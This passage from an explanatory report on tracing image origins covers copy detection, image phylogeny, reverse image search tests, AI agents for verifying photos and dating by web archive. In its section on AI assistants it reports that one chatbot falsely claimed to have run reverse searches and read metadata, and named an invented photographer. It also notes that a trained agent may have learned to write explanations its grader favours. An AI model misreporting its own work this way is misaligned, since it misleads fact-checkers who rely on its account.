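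The challenge's dataset, DISC21, still matters because researchers trained some of the strongest copy detectors on it, including SSCD and the descriptor that won one of the two tracks in 2021. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested their methods on both a subset of DISC21 and the product photographs, so readers can directly compare the results on the two sets of images.

| Method | Precision on DISC21 subset | Precision on product photographs | Product photographs detected at the strict threshold |
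|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 descriptor winner | 0.917 | 0.815 | 75.5% |
| SSCD | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71.2% |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.444 | 0.703 | 61.2% |
| PDQ | 0.295 | 0.520 | 49.5% |
| DinoHash, 96 bits | 0.212 | 0.533 | 23.7% |

The 2021 winner scored more than twice as high as DINOv2 on the DISC21 subset, but the gap was much smaller on product photographs. The top methods had been trained on images altered with the same software used to make the DISC21 queries. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that published DISC21 scores overstate how far ahead those methods are on other images. The same caution applies to their own figures, since a detector that finds three-quarters of altered product photographs may do better or worse on pictures of floods or politicians.

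Screenshots were the worst case. When the researchers placed a photograph inside a screenshot template, the best method ranked the right original first only 18% of the time, and none of the older hashes ever did. As with Ben's screenshot, the fingerprint covered the surroundings as well as the picture. This is much worse than the DinoHash results might suggest, because Singhi and colleagues simulated screenshots by cropping and compressing, with no app around the picture. A fact-checker who receives a screenshot with the app still visible should crop it to the picture before searching.

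Near-copies caused most of the false matches. Sellers reuse designs, so one piece of artwork may appear on phone cases for several models. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed near-copies before the main test, including 6,015 images from the collection. When they left the near-copies in and allowed false matches on 1% of searches for unregistered images, the detection rates of the ten methods they checked fell to 24% or less, because a threshold strict enough to exclude the near-copies also excluded most real copies. A provider's collection would probably contain even more near-copies, because people often generate several versions of an idea before choosing one.

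Checking each match more closely did not improve detection. The researchers looked for distinctive points in both images and tested whether they lined up geometrically. At a comparable limit on false matches, detection with DINOv2 was 60.9% with this check and 61.2% without it. The remaining false matches were mostly near-copies of registered designs, and their points lined up too. The check can show that two images share content, but not that they are the same item. Young and colleagues reject fingerprinting as a method of high-confidence validation.

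Fingerprints and watermarks fail on different copies, so using both helps. In a combined test, one or the other succeeded on 69% of altered image copies. They can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC code, an international standard fingerprint, enough to exceed its match threshold for 62% of images. A provider that marks its images therefore has to consider whether to fingerprint them before or after adding the watermark.

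None of the 35 alterations in the main test used an AI tool to redraw the picture. The figures measure how well fingerprints survive ordinary editing and reposting, which generated images often go through, but not what happens when someone feeds the image back into a generator.

### Working out which copy came from which

Matching groups copies but doesn't put them in order. Dias and colleagues developed *image phylogeny* in the early 2010s to try to reconstruct the copies' family tree from the pictures alone. The name comes from biology, where a phylogeny is a tree of descent.

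The method relies on many edits being easy to make but hard to undo. Cropping a picture, for example, removes edges that nobody can recover from the crop. For every pair of images, the software estimates two difference scores, one for each direction. To score A to B, it aligns A with B, adjusts A's colours to match, compresses the result as B was compressed, and measures the remaining difference. A low score means that somebody could easily have made B from A. The software then repeats the process from B to A.

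Suppose a fact-checker has three copies of a picture and the software produces these costs:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 7 |
| B | 9 | – | 3 |
| C | 10 | 8 | – |

A could be Ana's full picture, B could be Ben's crop of it, and C could be a repost of the crop with text added. Making C from B takes less editing than making it from A because B is already cropped.

The software then looks for the tree with the lowest total, in which one image is the ancestor and each of the others has exactly one parent. If A is the ancestor, the lowest-total tree runs from A to B to C and totals 2 + 3 = 5. If B is the ancestor, both A and C derive directly from it, for a total of 9 + 3 = 12. If C is the ancestor, the tree runs from C to A to B and totals 10 + 2 = 12. The first total is the lowest, so the software infers that A is the ancestor.

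The size of the gap between the totals also matters. Here the best tree with a different ancestor has a total more than twice as large, so small errors in the underlying values wouldn't change the result. If the totals had been 5 and 5.2, the fact-checker would have little reason to prefer A.

A is the ancestor only among these three images, since the search may have missed an earlier copy. The software will also produce a tree from unrelated images. Given three pictures generated separately from one prompt, it would still label one of them the ancestor. Somebody first has to establish that the images are variants of the same image, and the false matches described above make this the least reliable step.

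To handle composites, Moreira and colleagues replaced the tree with *provenance graphs*, in which an image can have more than one parent. Their system first searches a large collection for images that share content with the query. It then searches again using the parts of the query that don't appear in the best match, which can find the source of a pasted-in face or object. It then compares the retrieved images with each other and draws arrows between them. For a composite like the supposed fight between Pacquiao and Ali, this could find the photographs each boxer was taken from, if the collection contains them.

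Finding the earliest version can also help when testing whether AI made an image. Detectors can give very different scores to different copies, since each round of resizing and compression removes some of the evidence, so earlier research recommended testing the oldest copy available. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) points out that such copies can be difficult to retrieve and proposes combining the detector's scores across all the copies found, taking account of their quality. In its experiments, this worked better than relying on the earliest posted copy. Collecting the copies may therefore help a fact-checker even if they can't work out the order in which the copies were posted.

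### When AI extends or redraws an image

Image phylogeny assumes that edits mostly remove information, but AI tools routinely add it. Suppose someone uses a generator to extend a real photograph on every side. Cropping the extended picture gives back the original exactly, but no ordinary edit turns the original into the extended picture. Because the method infers ancestry from which image is easier to turn into the other, it wrongly identifies the AI picture as the ancestor of the photograph.

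AI upscaling causes a similar error. It turns a small, blurry image into a large, sharp one by inventing plausible detail. Shrinking the sharp version produces an image very like the blurry original, so the original looks like a shrunken copy of the sharp one.

If a generator redraws the whole image, the software may be unable to tell which picture came from the other. Every pixel is new, and faces, windows and lettering may have shifted or changed shape, so the software struggles to align the two pictures. The measured mismatch is high and roughly equal in both directions. Traces of compression, which Lai and colleagues use to decide the direction of an arrow, don't help much because the generator saves its output as a new file and the traces in the source image are unlikely to survive the redrawing.

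In 2025, Wang and colleagues studied how to search a collection for the source of an image made by *image translation*, in which a generator redraws an existing image according to a written instruction. Networks trained to match translations from one generator did poorly on translations from another, a serious drawback because fact-checkers usually don't know which generator someone used. Their solution starts from the compressed representation that many generators use internally to encode an image. They found that a single linear transformation of this representation, learned from examples, brought translations closer to their sources and also worked for other generators.

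*EditTrack* (2025) deals with the next step, when an investigator already has a possible source image. It tests whether a suspicious image was made from that source with an AI editing model, and if so, which model. It runs a further round of AI editing and uses the artefacts that editing leaves as evidence. It outperformed existing techniques for detecting and attributing AI images, which its developers had adapted to the task. This is close to what a fact-checker would need if Ana had uploaded a real photograph of the station and asked for the flood to be added. But the fact-checker would have to find that photograph first, and no search would find it if Ana took it herself and never posted it.

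## Tests of reverse search engines and AI assistants

Unlike a researcher in a laboratory test, someone who uploads a picture to a public search engine doesn't know which images the engine holds. If a search for Ben's picture returns nothing, the engine may never have crawled Ana's post, may have since dropped it, or may hold a copy and fail to match it. Published tests mostly measure how often the last of these happens, because the testers pick images that the engines should already have.

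### What the engines return

Google, Bing, Yandex and Baidu find images by crawling the web pages that contain them. According to Jones and Oyen (2022), in *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine*, each result contains the address of an image, the address of the page it appears on, and a thumbnail that the search engine hosts. The thumbnail can outlast the image, so it may be a fact-checker's only trace of a deleted copy.

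All four engines offer a list of pages containing the uploaded image or a nearly identical one, and a gallery of images that look similar but may have no other connection to it. TinEye focuses on copies and their variants. Google's image search now runs through Google Lens.

TinEye dates images by its own crawler's visits. Fact Check Explorer, Google's search tool for published fact checks, also shows when Google first indexed an image, according to Google News Initiative's *Introduction to AI for Journalists*. Sorting by such a date lists copies in the order one company's crawler reached them. If the crawler visits a busy news site every hour and Ana's page once a month, a newspaper's later copy could appear older than hers.

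### Why similar images mislead

A gallery of similar images is useful for a photograph of a real event because other people often photographed the same thing, but there are no other photographs of an invented event. For Ana's flooded station, an engine might return photographs of real floods in other cities, stock photographs of stations, and flooded stations that other people generated from nearly the same prompt, none of which derives from her picture.

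A hurried user could mistake one of the real photographs for the original and conclude that somebody had edited it. An older lookalike could be worse, because it would seem to show that the picture existed before the generator did. Google's "About this image" panel makes this mistake easy because it shows when Google first saw an image "or similar images", as Hebbar and Savčak explain in *3 new ways to check images and sources online*. If the panel gave a 2019 date for Ana's picture, that date might belong to a different picture.

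The user therefore has to open the older result and compare details such as the lettering on signs and where people are standing. If one picture is an ordinary crop or repost of the other, these details match wherever the two overlap. Many of them will usually differ if the pictures were generated separately from the same prompt.

### The 2022 comparison of four engines

Jones and Oyen made the most systematic comparison of the general engines. In January 2022 they searched Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, for "photo", "photograph", "diagram" and "schematic", and kept 380 different images. They chose this library because search engines index it well. They reduced the images to 640 pixels wide, removed the metadata and gave every file the same neutral name, so that the engines could use only the picture itself. In June they uploaded the images to all four engines and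 saved up to 100 results of each kind per search, 154,191 in total.

Nobody could check that many results by eye, so the researchers used two perceptual hashes to decide which thumbnails matched the uploaded image.

In the lists of pages containing the image, Google's first result was correct for 0.8191 of photographs and Yandex's for 0.8297. (The body of the paper gives very slightly lower figures.) These rates leave out searches that produced no results, and there were many of those:

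| Engine | Photograph searches with "pages containing this image" results, out of 99 | Photograph searches with "similar images" results, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 38 | 77 |
| Bing | 50 | 85 |
| Google | 76 | 79 |
| Yandex | 94 | 94 |

If a search without results counts as a failure, Google found about 62 of the 99 photographs (63%) and Yandex about 78 (79%). Some searches may have come back empty because the researchers' software failed rather than the engines, so the true figures probably lie between these and the published ones. Either way, Yandex's lead over Google is larger than in the published figures.

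In Google's gallery of similar images, fewer than 15% of the top results were the uploaded picture, whichever type of image the researchers used. Jones and Oyen suspect that the gallery is meant to show a variety of pictures rather than the same one. A fact-checker who looks only at the gallery could therefore miss a copy that Google has indexed and would show in the other list.

The engines were much worse at finding diagrams than photographs. Judged by one of the two hashes, Google's first result was correct for 82% of photographs but only 34% of diagrams, and the gap grew to 54 percentage points over the first ten results. Judged by the other hash, Yandex's first result was correct for 83% of photographs and 51% of diagrams. People also generate fake maps, charts and infographics, which may be harder to trace than fake photographs.

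Index size doesn't explain which engine did best. Jones and Oyen estimated index sizes by searching each engine for the word "Wikipedia". Google reported 12.5 billion pages and Yandex 5 million. These counts are rough, but only an enormous error would reverse their order. The ranking has also changed over time. Nieuwenhuysen found Google better than TinEye in 2013 and better than both TinEye and Yandex in 2018. In 2020, Bitirim and colleagues judged Google's precision poor, at 52% for 25 test images. Fact-checkers therefore have good reason to try several engines rather than rely on a ranking from 2022.

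### What a test with known targets leaves out

The Wikimedia images were close to the easiest case for a search engine because they were old, public, unaltered apart from resizing, and hosted on a site that every engine crawls. Jones and Oyen planned to repeat the test with cropped, rotated and recoloured images, but the 2022 results don't cover them.

More importantly, the test measures the chance of finding a copy that is in the index. A fact-checker also needs to know the chance that a copy is there at all. The chance of success is

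P(found) = P(indexed) × P(found, if indexed)

If Yandex held one in five posts like Ana's and found 79% of the pictures it held, a search would succeed about 16% of the time. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of such posts Yandex holds. The share could be close to zero for posts on a platform that blocks crawlers, and it falls when people delete posts before a crawler arrives.

Published fact checks don't show how often reverse searches succeed. Dufour and colleagues found that almost every fact check that mentioned a reverse search mentioned a successful one. Fact-checkers presumably see little point in writing up searches that found nothing.

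The test also used only images that were in the index, so it can't measure how often an engine presents a lookalike as a copy, which is the error that matters most for a newly generated picture. To measure this, researchers would have to generate pictures, publish some and keep the rest private, wait for crawlers to index the published ones, and then search for all of them. No published audit of public engines appears to use AI-generated images as queries in this way.

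The closest recent study, *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), tested whether Google Lens could find the original footage behind videos in a misinformation benchmark. It submitted 16 frames from each video one by one and collected the top ten results for each frame, up to 160 web addresses per video. Lens found the source for 26% of the videos. A system that searched by text, using the names, places and events it recognised in a video, found the source for up to 60% while examining no more than six candidates per video.

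This result occurs because Google doesn't reliably index the frames inside a video, though Lens can match a frame that resembles the video's thumbnail or cover image. It probably has little bearing on still images, which Google indexes directly. But it does suggest searching with a description of the event as well as the picture. If the picture is a still from an AI-generated video, the description may be the only way to find the video.

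### AI assistants that search by description

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real instead of using a search engine. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test of this by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave ten news photographs by professional photojournalists to seven AI models, which were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked each model whether the picture was real and for its location, date and source.

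Of the 280 queries, 14 (5%) produced a fully correct answer, with the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 was the best model, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct. The photographs were easy test cases for a search engine, because news sites had published all of them, often with the photographer's name underneath.

According to the Tow Center, most of the models described the photograph in words, searched the web for the description, and refined the search with what they found, without ever comparing pixels. One description can fit many photographs. Given a picture of a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, taken after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, o4-mini-high identified it as a kitchen hit by shelling in Ukraine.

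Early errors in the chain also carried through to the end. In a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, one person wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. Grok combined this with the European-looking street and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. Perplexity used the licence plate, the buildings and the muddy water to identify the flood correctly, then searched for photographers who had covered it and found the right one. This was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity got completely right.

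The explanation fits these mistakes, but it is based partly on the models' descriptions of their own methods, which were sometimes invented. Copilot claimed to have searched Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex and to have extracted metadata that the file didn't contain. It then attributed a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to "John Smith" at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. A fact-checker should ask an assistant for the address of a page containing the picture and open it. GPT-5 sometimes provided such addresses, which the Tow Center took as a sign that the model occasionally ran a real reverse search.

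Every model also labelled at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza, writing that a thorough reverse search had not found it in reputable outlets and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press if it were real. News media had in fact published the picture, and failing to find it would not have justified the conclusion that it was AI-generated.

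The 5% figure describes assistants from mid-2025. Several newer generations of models have since replaced them, so the figure shouldn't be applied to current assistants. A newer assistant can still describe photographs that don't exist, as Novak found in October 2026 with Gemini and the golf-course picture. The Tow Center used only real photographs, so its test doesn't measure how often an assistant would accept a generated picture as real.

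The assistants' one advantage over search engines was that they could combine small clues such as vegetation, architecture and blurred signs to suggest where somebody took a photograph, even if no earlier copy was online. This helps less with generated pictures. An assistant could easily suggest a plausible location for Ana's station, because the image generator learned what stations look like from real ones.

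### Joining search to other checks

A description-based search fails partly because the assistant has no tool for matching pixels, but developers can give it one. Zlatkova, Nakov and Koychev tried an early version of this idea in *Fact-Checking Meets Fauxtography* (2019), using Google's Vision API, which lets software run reverse image searches automatically. For each image, they collected up to 50 web pages containing it and removed those from known fact-checking sites. A classifier then used evidence such as the share of pages from reliable news outlets, and how closely their headlines matched a claim about the image, to predict whether the claim was true.

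The classifier was right on 63% of image claims from Snopes, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose to 80% when the test also included Reuters' pictures of the year. All the Reuters captions were true, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise widely published agency photographs.

Google DeepMind's Backstory is an experimental tool built on Gemini. According to Sud and Bregler (2025), in *Exploring the context of online images with Backstory*, it checks whether AI generated an image, whether somebody altered it, and when and where it has appeared online. Users receive a written report and can ask follow-up questions. Sud and Bregler give no accuracy figures. Outsiders can't easily measure the tool's accuracy because Google restricts access to working journalists and verification professionals with a company email address, according to its *SynthID Detector & Backstory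 onboarding form*, last updated in June 2026.

A mobile app described in *Origin Lens* (2026) first looks for a C2PA manifest, then for traces of AI generators in ordinary metadata, then for a watermark. It runs a reverse search last, and only if the user agrees. The designers ranked the checks by how much confidence each one deserves. That order makes sense for identifying the system that generated an image, but it should be reversed for finding the image's first publication.

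### EviScene

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) contains the most detailed evaluation of a combined tool. The tool, also called EviScene, is an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a tool and uses the result to choose the next step. It receives a picture without a caption and can take up to 24 actions to establish whether the situation shown is factual. It can zoom in on details, read text, search the web by words, run a reverse search through a Google Lens service, open the pages it finds, and compare the picture with others.

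EviScene's verdict is "supported" if the event happened as shown and "refuted" if the image misrepresents it, whether the image is generated or a real photograph. The verdict therefore doesn't identify the image's origin in any of the four senses, but it does address what readers of Ben's post probably care about most, which is whether the station flooded.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,527 images, some collected from the web and some made with three current generators. They made many of the false images by changing one detail of a documented event. For example, an image might show a museum holding its opening when the building was still under construction. Similar images are legitimately useful in such cases because a reverse search may find no copy of the fake but can still find real pictures of the museum for the agent to compare with it.

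The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and refuted images. A stricter measure counted an answer only if the verdict was right and the explanation gave sufficient evidence for it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Right, with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, image only | 75.87% | 3.67% |
| GPT-5.5, with EviScene's tools | 78.13% | 50.49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, image only | 75.64% | 9.10% |
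| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with tools | 81.57% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, image only | 65.70% | 1.70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with tools | 72.34% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with tools and training | 79.05% | 52.26% |

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 4,872 investigations by a much larger model. They then trained it on corrections to mistakes in its own investigations.

The tools raised the accuracy of the two strongest models by only two to six points. Their main benefit was evidence that a person could check. Some of that benefit was inevitable, since a model without tools has no web pages to cite. Even so, an answer that links to a construction schedule is more useful to a fact-checker than an equally accurate answer without a source.

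Disabling the image-retrieval tools lowered the trained model's accuracy from 79.05% to 74.52%, and its score on the stricter measure from 52.26% to 40.01%. Disabling web search reduced performance slightly more. Image retrieval probably includes searching for pictures by text as well as reverse search, so the contribution of reverse search alone is unknown.

The small trained model's scores may also be somewhat too high. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the final answers and had helped choose the corrections used in training, so the trained model could have learned to write explanations that this grader tends to accept.

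Balanced accuracy of 79% would also produce many false alarms in everyday use. The trained model supported 80% of true images and refuted 78% of false ones. If a newsroom checked 1,000 pictures and 100 were false, the model would refute 78 of the false pictures and about 180 of the true ones, so roughly 70% of its "refuted" verdicts would be wrong. The model could help editors decide what to investigate first, but they couldn't publish its verdicts unchecked.

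### Whether searching helps ordinary users

People need some help because they are poor at telling AI-generated images from photographs by eye. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 website visitors to sort real photographs from images made with the generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and improved little with practice. Pavão chose difficult images, so people may do better on typical AI-generated images.

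*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*, a preregistered experiment with 1,336 people, provides the best evidence that outside checks help. It compared five short lessons. Some participants learned to look for suspicious features in a news item itself, such as odd formatting. Others learned to consult outside sources through reverse image search and lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sites say about it.

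People who learned to look for suspicious features became more sceptical of both true and false news. Those who learned to consult outside sources believed more of the true news and less of the false, and they used the skills more often than the control group did. The study measured belief in news rather than in pictures, and because the lesson combined reverse search with lateral reading, the results don't show how much reverse search contributed.

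Qian, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Fighting cheapfakes*, studied a lesson designed to motivate people to use reverse search. They focused on real images presented in a false context. Such a lesson could backfire with generated images if people learn to treat an empty result as a sign that an image is new and therefore real.

The effort involved is another obstacle. According to *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), reverse search can help people recognise deepfakes, but it is mentally demanding, takes time and has to be repeated for every suspicious picture. Pavão's participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image, which is hardly long enough to upload one and read the results.

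## What web archives and timestamps can prove about dates

The earliest known copy of an image is useful only if its date is right. The dates shown with old copies come from archives, search engines, platforms, web servers and the people who wrote the pages, and some are much easier to fake than others. Web archives usually provide the most reliable dates, because the archive itself records the time and its operator normally has no stake in the dispute.

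### How an archive makes and dates a capture

The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit, runs the Wayback Machine, which holds more than a trillion pages, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. A capture begins when a user submits a page's address or when the archive's *crawler*, a program that visits pages automatically, requests the page. The website's server replies with the page's code and *headers*, short lines of information about the reply. The archive stores both with the time on its own clock. It then finds the images' addresses in the code and requests each image separately.

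The Wayback Machine puts the capture time in the address of the archived page. If the address contains 20041209190926, the archive captured the page at 19:09:26 on 9 December 2004, in Coordinated Universal Time.

The headers can supply a second date. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, distinguish the capture time from the Last-Modified time, which the original server sends to show when the file last changed. Their conference slides, *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages* (2015), give the example of a picture captured in February 2006 with a Last-Modified time in February 2003. The archive's record proves that the picture existed by 2006. It may well be three years older, but the only evidence for that is a date the website controlled.

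### Which dates are easiest to get wrong

A date that is too early can make a new picture look old, while one that is too late does little harm because the picture did exist by then. The table ranks five kinds of date by how easily they can be too early, with the most reliable at the top.

| Date | Who sets it | How it could be too early |
|---|---|---|
| Capture time of the image file | The archive | The archive's operator alters the record |
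| Search engine's first-crawl date | The search company | The date belongs to the page or to a lookalike |
| Post time | The platform | Someone swaps the picture in an old post, or the platform allows backdating |
| Last-Modified time | The website's server | The site's owner changes the file's date |
| Date printed on the page | Whoever wrote the page | The writer types an earlier date |

The order is approximate. Anyone can open an archive capture and see the picture, whereas a search engine usually shows a date without a copy of what its crawler saw. A large platform's post time may be just as reliable as either if the fact-checker reads it on the live post. The date in a screenshot is only part of the image, so anyone can edit it.

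*Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) describes why dates for web pages can be ambiguous or wrong. Printed dates often lack a time zone, and British and American writers put the day and month in different orders, so 03/04/2026 could be 3 April or 4 March. Many servers are deliberately set to send a recent Last-Modified time so that search engines keep crawling the site. This makes old pages look new, which is less harmful than making new pages look old.

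### Old pages with newer pictures

An archive requests images separately, so it may save an image hours or years before or after the page. Crawlers space out their requests to avoid overloading websites, and the archive may already hold a copy of an image from another visit. When somebody opens an archived page, the archive typically uses the copy of each image captured closest in time to the page, but it displays only the page's date.

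Ainsworth and colleagues examined a weather forecast page that the Internet Archive had captured in December 2004. The page had 128 embedded parts, including images and advertisements. The archive had captured the oldest part 1.8 months before the page and the newest 8.1 years after it. The forecast mentioned clouds and a chance of rain, but the satellite image beside it showed clear weather because the archive had captured the image nine months later.

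An archived page can display an image that was saved years after the page itself, which could mislead someone tracing a generated image. Suppose a website reuses the address "latest.jpg" for whatever picture it is featuring. If the archive saved the page in 2015 but first saved the file in 2026, a reader could see a 2026 picture on a page dated 2015. The fact-checker should therefore open the image by itself in the archive and read the capture time in the image's archive address. Social networks usually give each upload a new address, so the problem is less likely there.

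Wikis can cause the same confusion without any archive. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) explains that MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, displayed old revisions of a page with the old text but the current version of each image.

The Last-Modified time can sometimes show whether the combination is genuine. Suppose the archive captured Ben's page on 10 March and the picture on 12 March:

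- If the picture's Last-Modified time is 9 March, the picture already existed in that form when the archive saved the page.
- If it is 11 March, somebody changed the file after the archive saved the page, so the archived version shows a combination that did not exist on 10 March.
- If it is missing, the picture probably did not exist in that form on 10 March, because servers tend to omit the header for content they create on request.

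If the archive had captured the picture only on 8 March, before it captured the page, the picture could have changed by 10 March. All these conclusions depend on the server having reported the Last-Modified time correctly.

Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel applied these rules on a large scale in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015). According to their slides, 2,756 of the 4,000 web addresses they started with were in an archive. They took one capture per month of each page, for a total of about 82,000 archived pages with 1.6 million embedded parts. At most 38.7% of the archived pages were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete.

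The title makes the result sound worse than it is. A page failed the stricter test if any part was missing, even an invisible spacer or an advertisement, and on average about 24% of a page's parts were missing. In many other cases the dates could not settle the matter. The figures for individual parts are more useful to somebody dating one picture:

| Did the embedded part exist in that form when the archive saved the page? | Closest capture | Capture chosen using Last-Modified |
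|---|---|---|
| Yes | 47.0% | 65.2% |
| Possibly | 37.5% | 18.4% |
| Probably not | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| No | 7.6% | 8.6% |

The middle column shows the Wayback Machine's method at the time, and the right-hand column shows an alternative the researchers proposed. With the Wayback Machine's method, about one part in thirteen was demonstrably from the wrong time.

The slides also conclude that at least 5% of pages contained such a part. On the average page, 5.3% of the parts were demonstrably wrong, so if most affected pages had only one or two wrong parts, far more than 5% of pages would be affected. These results describe the web of 2015 and earlier, so the exact percentages may no longer hold, but checking the image's own capture time takes only a moment.

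### Carbon dating a web page

An archive's first capture often comes long after publication. SalahEldeen and Nelson therefore built a tool called Carbon Date, which looks for six traces of a page and takes the oldest. The name is only an analogy, since the tool measures nothing in the page itself. For the website mementoweb.org it found these dates:

| Trace | Date |
|---|---|
| First capture in a public archive | 30 September 2009 |
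| First tweet linking to the page | 9 November 2009 |
| Google's crawl date | 16 November 2009 |
| First link from another web page | 16 January 2011 |
| First shortened link on Bitly | 24 March 2011 |
| Last-Modified time | 20 April 2012 |

The tool's estimate was 30 September 2009. The archive was first in this case, which was unusual. SalahEldeen and Nelson tested the tool on 1,200 pages whose creation dates they knew, including news articles, blog posts, videos and the home pages of popular websites. It produced a date for 910 pages (76%) and got the day right for 393 (33%). Google gave the closest date for 370 pages, Twitter for 236 and the archives for only 152.

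Taking the oldest date works well if no trace can be dated earlier than the page itself. An archive can't capture a page that doesn't exist yet, and people normally can't tweet a link to one. But a single false early date determines the answer, even if the other five traces contradict it. The tool discards archive dates before 1995, which catches only the most obvious errors. A fact-checker could also require a second trace with a date close to the oldest, and check that it wasn't copied from the first.

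The test pages also came largely from well-known sites, so the tool would probably do worse on a stranger's post. The tool depended on outside services, and Topsy, which supplied the Twitter dates, has since closed. More importantly, it dates an address rather than the picture there. If Ben had added the flood picture to a blog page he created in 2009, the tool could correctly date the page to 2009 without dating the picture.

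### What an old or recent capture says about AI

A copy of an image that predates a generator's release rules out that generator. A trustworthy capture that predates every capable generator therefore rules out AI generation. The cutoff is the date when the first capable generator appeared, written here as *g*.

The choice of *g* depends on what the image shows. Researchers introduced generative adversarial networks, an early method for making synthetic images, in 2014, and by the end of 2018 the best could produce faces that looked like photographs. Systems that could turn a written request into a realistic scene reached the public in 2022. A 2012 capture of the flooded station would rule out AI generation. A 2020 capture would make AI generation very unlikely for a detailed scene of a crowded station, but not for a close-up portrait. Researchers may have had capable systems before the public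 did, so a fact-checker should leave a margin of at least a year.

The test works with any copy older than *g*, even if it is not the earliest. But the fact-checker has to confirm that the date belongs to the image file, that nobody has altered the capture, and that the archived image is the same picture rather than a lookalike. The result also applies only to the archived version. Someone could use AI in 2026 to add a flood to a genuine photograph from 2012, so every important detail in the current version has to appear in the old one. An image from before generators could still be a staged scene, a film still or a conventional photomontage.

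A recent capture is much weaker evidence. If an archive first captured a picture yesterday, the capture proves only that the picture existed by then, not how it was made. The picture could be a new photograph, a newly generated image, or a 1985 print that somebody scanned last week. The lack of older captures is some evidence against its being a famous old press photograph, since archives would probably hold an earlier copy.

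### Which posts the archives miss

These tests depend on what archives hold. *How much of the Web is Archived?* (AlSum, 2011) reported that archives held between 16% and 79% of web addresses, depending on the source of the sample. Popular pages were more likely to be archived. The average for the whole web is therefore a poor guide to the chance that an archive holds Ana's post.

Pages also disappear before anyone saves them. A Pew Research Center study found that 38% of pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) estimates that the Wayback Machine has rescued roughly 15% of lost pages. SalahEldeen and Nelson cite earlier work in which about 11% of material shared online about major events vanished within a year. If Ben deletes his post before anyone archives it, nobody can archive it later.

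Social networks are particularly hard to archive. A crawler usually visits without an account, so if a platform shows a post only to logged-in users, the archive may save a login page. Many platforms also load posts with scripts after the page opens, so a capture can contain the page layout without the picture. A fact-checker who saves a post should open the capture immediately to check that it includes the image.

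Some archives also delay publication. Portugal's Arquivo.pt makes captures available a year after it collects them.

Since 2025, websites have deliberately made archiving harder. In August of that year, Reddit announced that it would stop the Wayback Machine from crawling posts, comments and profiles, leaving only its homepage (Willison, 2025, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*, citing The Verge). Slashdot's *Reddit Will Block the Internet Archive* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Reddit's spokesperson blamed AI companies for scraping Reddit's data from the archive. An archived homepage might show that a popular image was on Reddit that day, but it won't include the discussion in which somebody admitted making it.

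News publishers followed for similar reasons. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) lists the Guardian, the New York Times, the Financial Times and many Gannett papers among those that block or limit the Internet Archive. The New York Times confirmed its block in a statement included in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, objecting that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies unauthorised access to its articles.

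Published counts of news sites that block the Internet Archive vary because they measure different groups of sites. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cites a Nieman Lab count from January 2026 of 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of the archive's crawlers. USA Today Co. owned 87% of them. Wired's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block one particular crawler. In May, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) added papers from chains including McClatchy and Tribune Publishing. No publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had scraped its articles through the Wayback Machine.

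The Wayback Machine may have captured a page even if it shows no capture. According to Wired, the Guardian allows the archive's crawler but filters its articles out of the public interface. Site owners can also ask the archive by email to exclude their pages, an option that The Intercept (2023) traces to 2017.

These blocks mainly affect evidence about new images. The test for whether an image existed before AI generators relies on captures from before 2022, and blocking the crawler today doesn't erase them. But a photograph often first appears with a date and the photographer's name on a news site. If archives can't save those pages, in a few years fact-checkers will find it harder to prove that a photograph from 2026 is genuine, or to show that a publisher later changed the picture or its caption.

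### The altered captures at archive.today

Fact-checkers who can't get a page from the Wayback Machine can try services that save pages on request. One of the most popular was archive.today, which has no connection to the Internet Archive. In February 2026 Wikipedia editors found that archive.today's operator had altered some captures.

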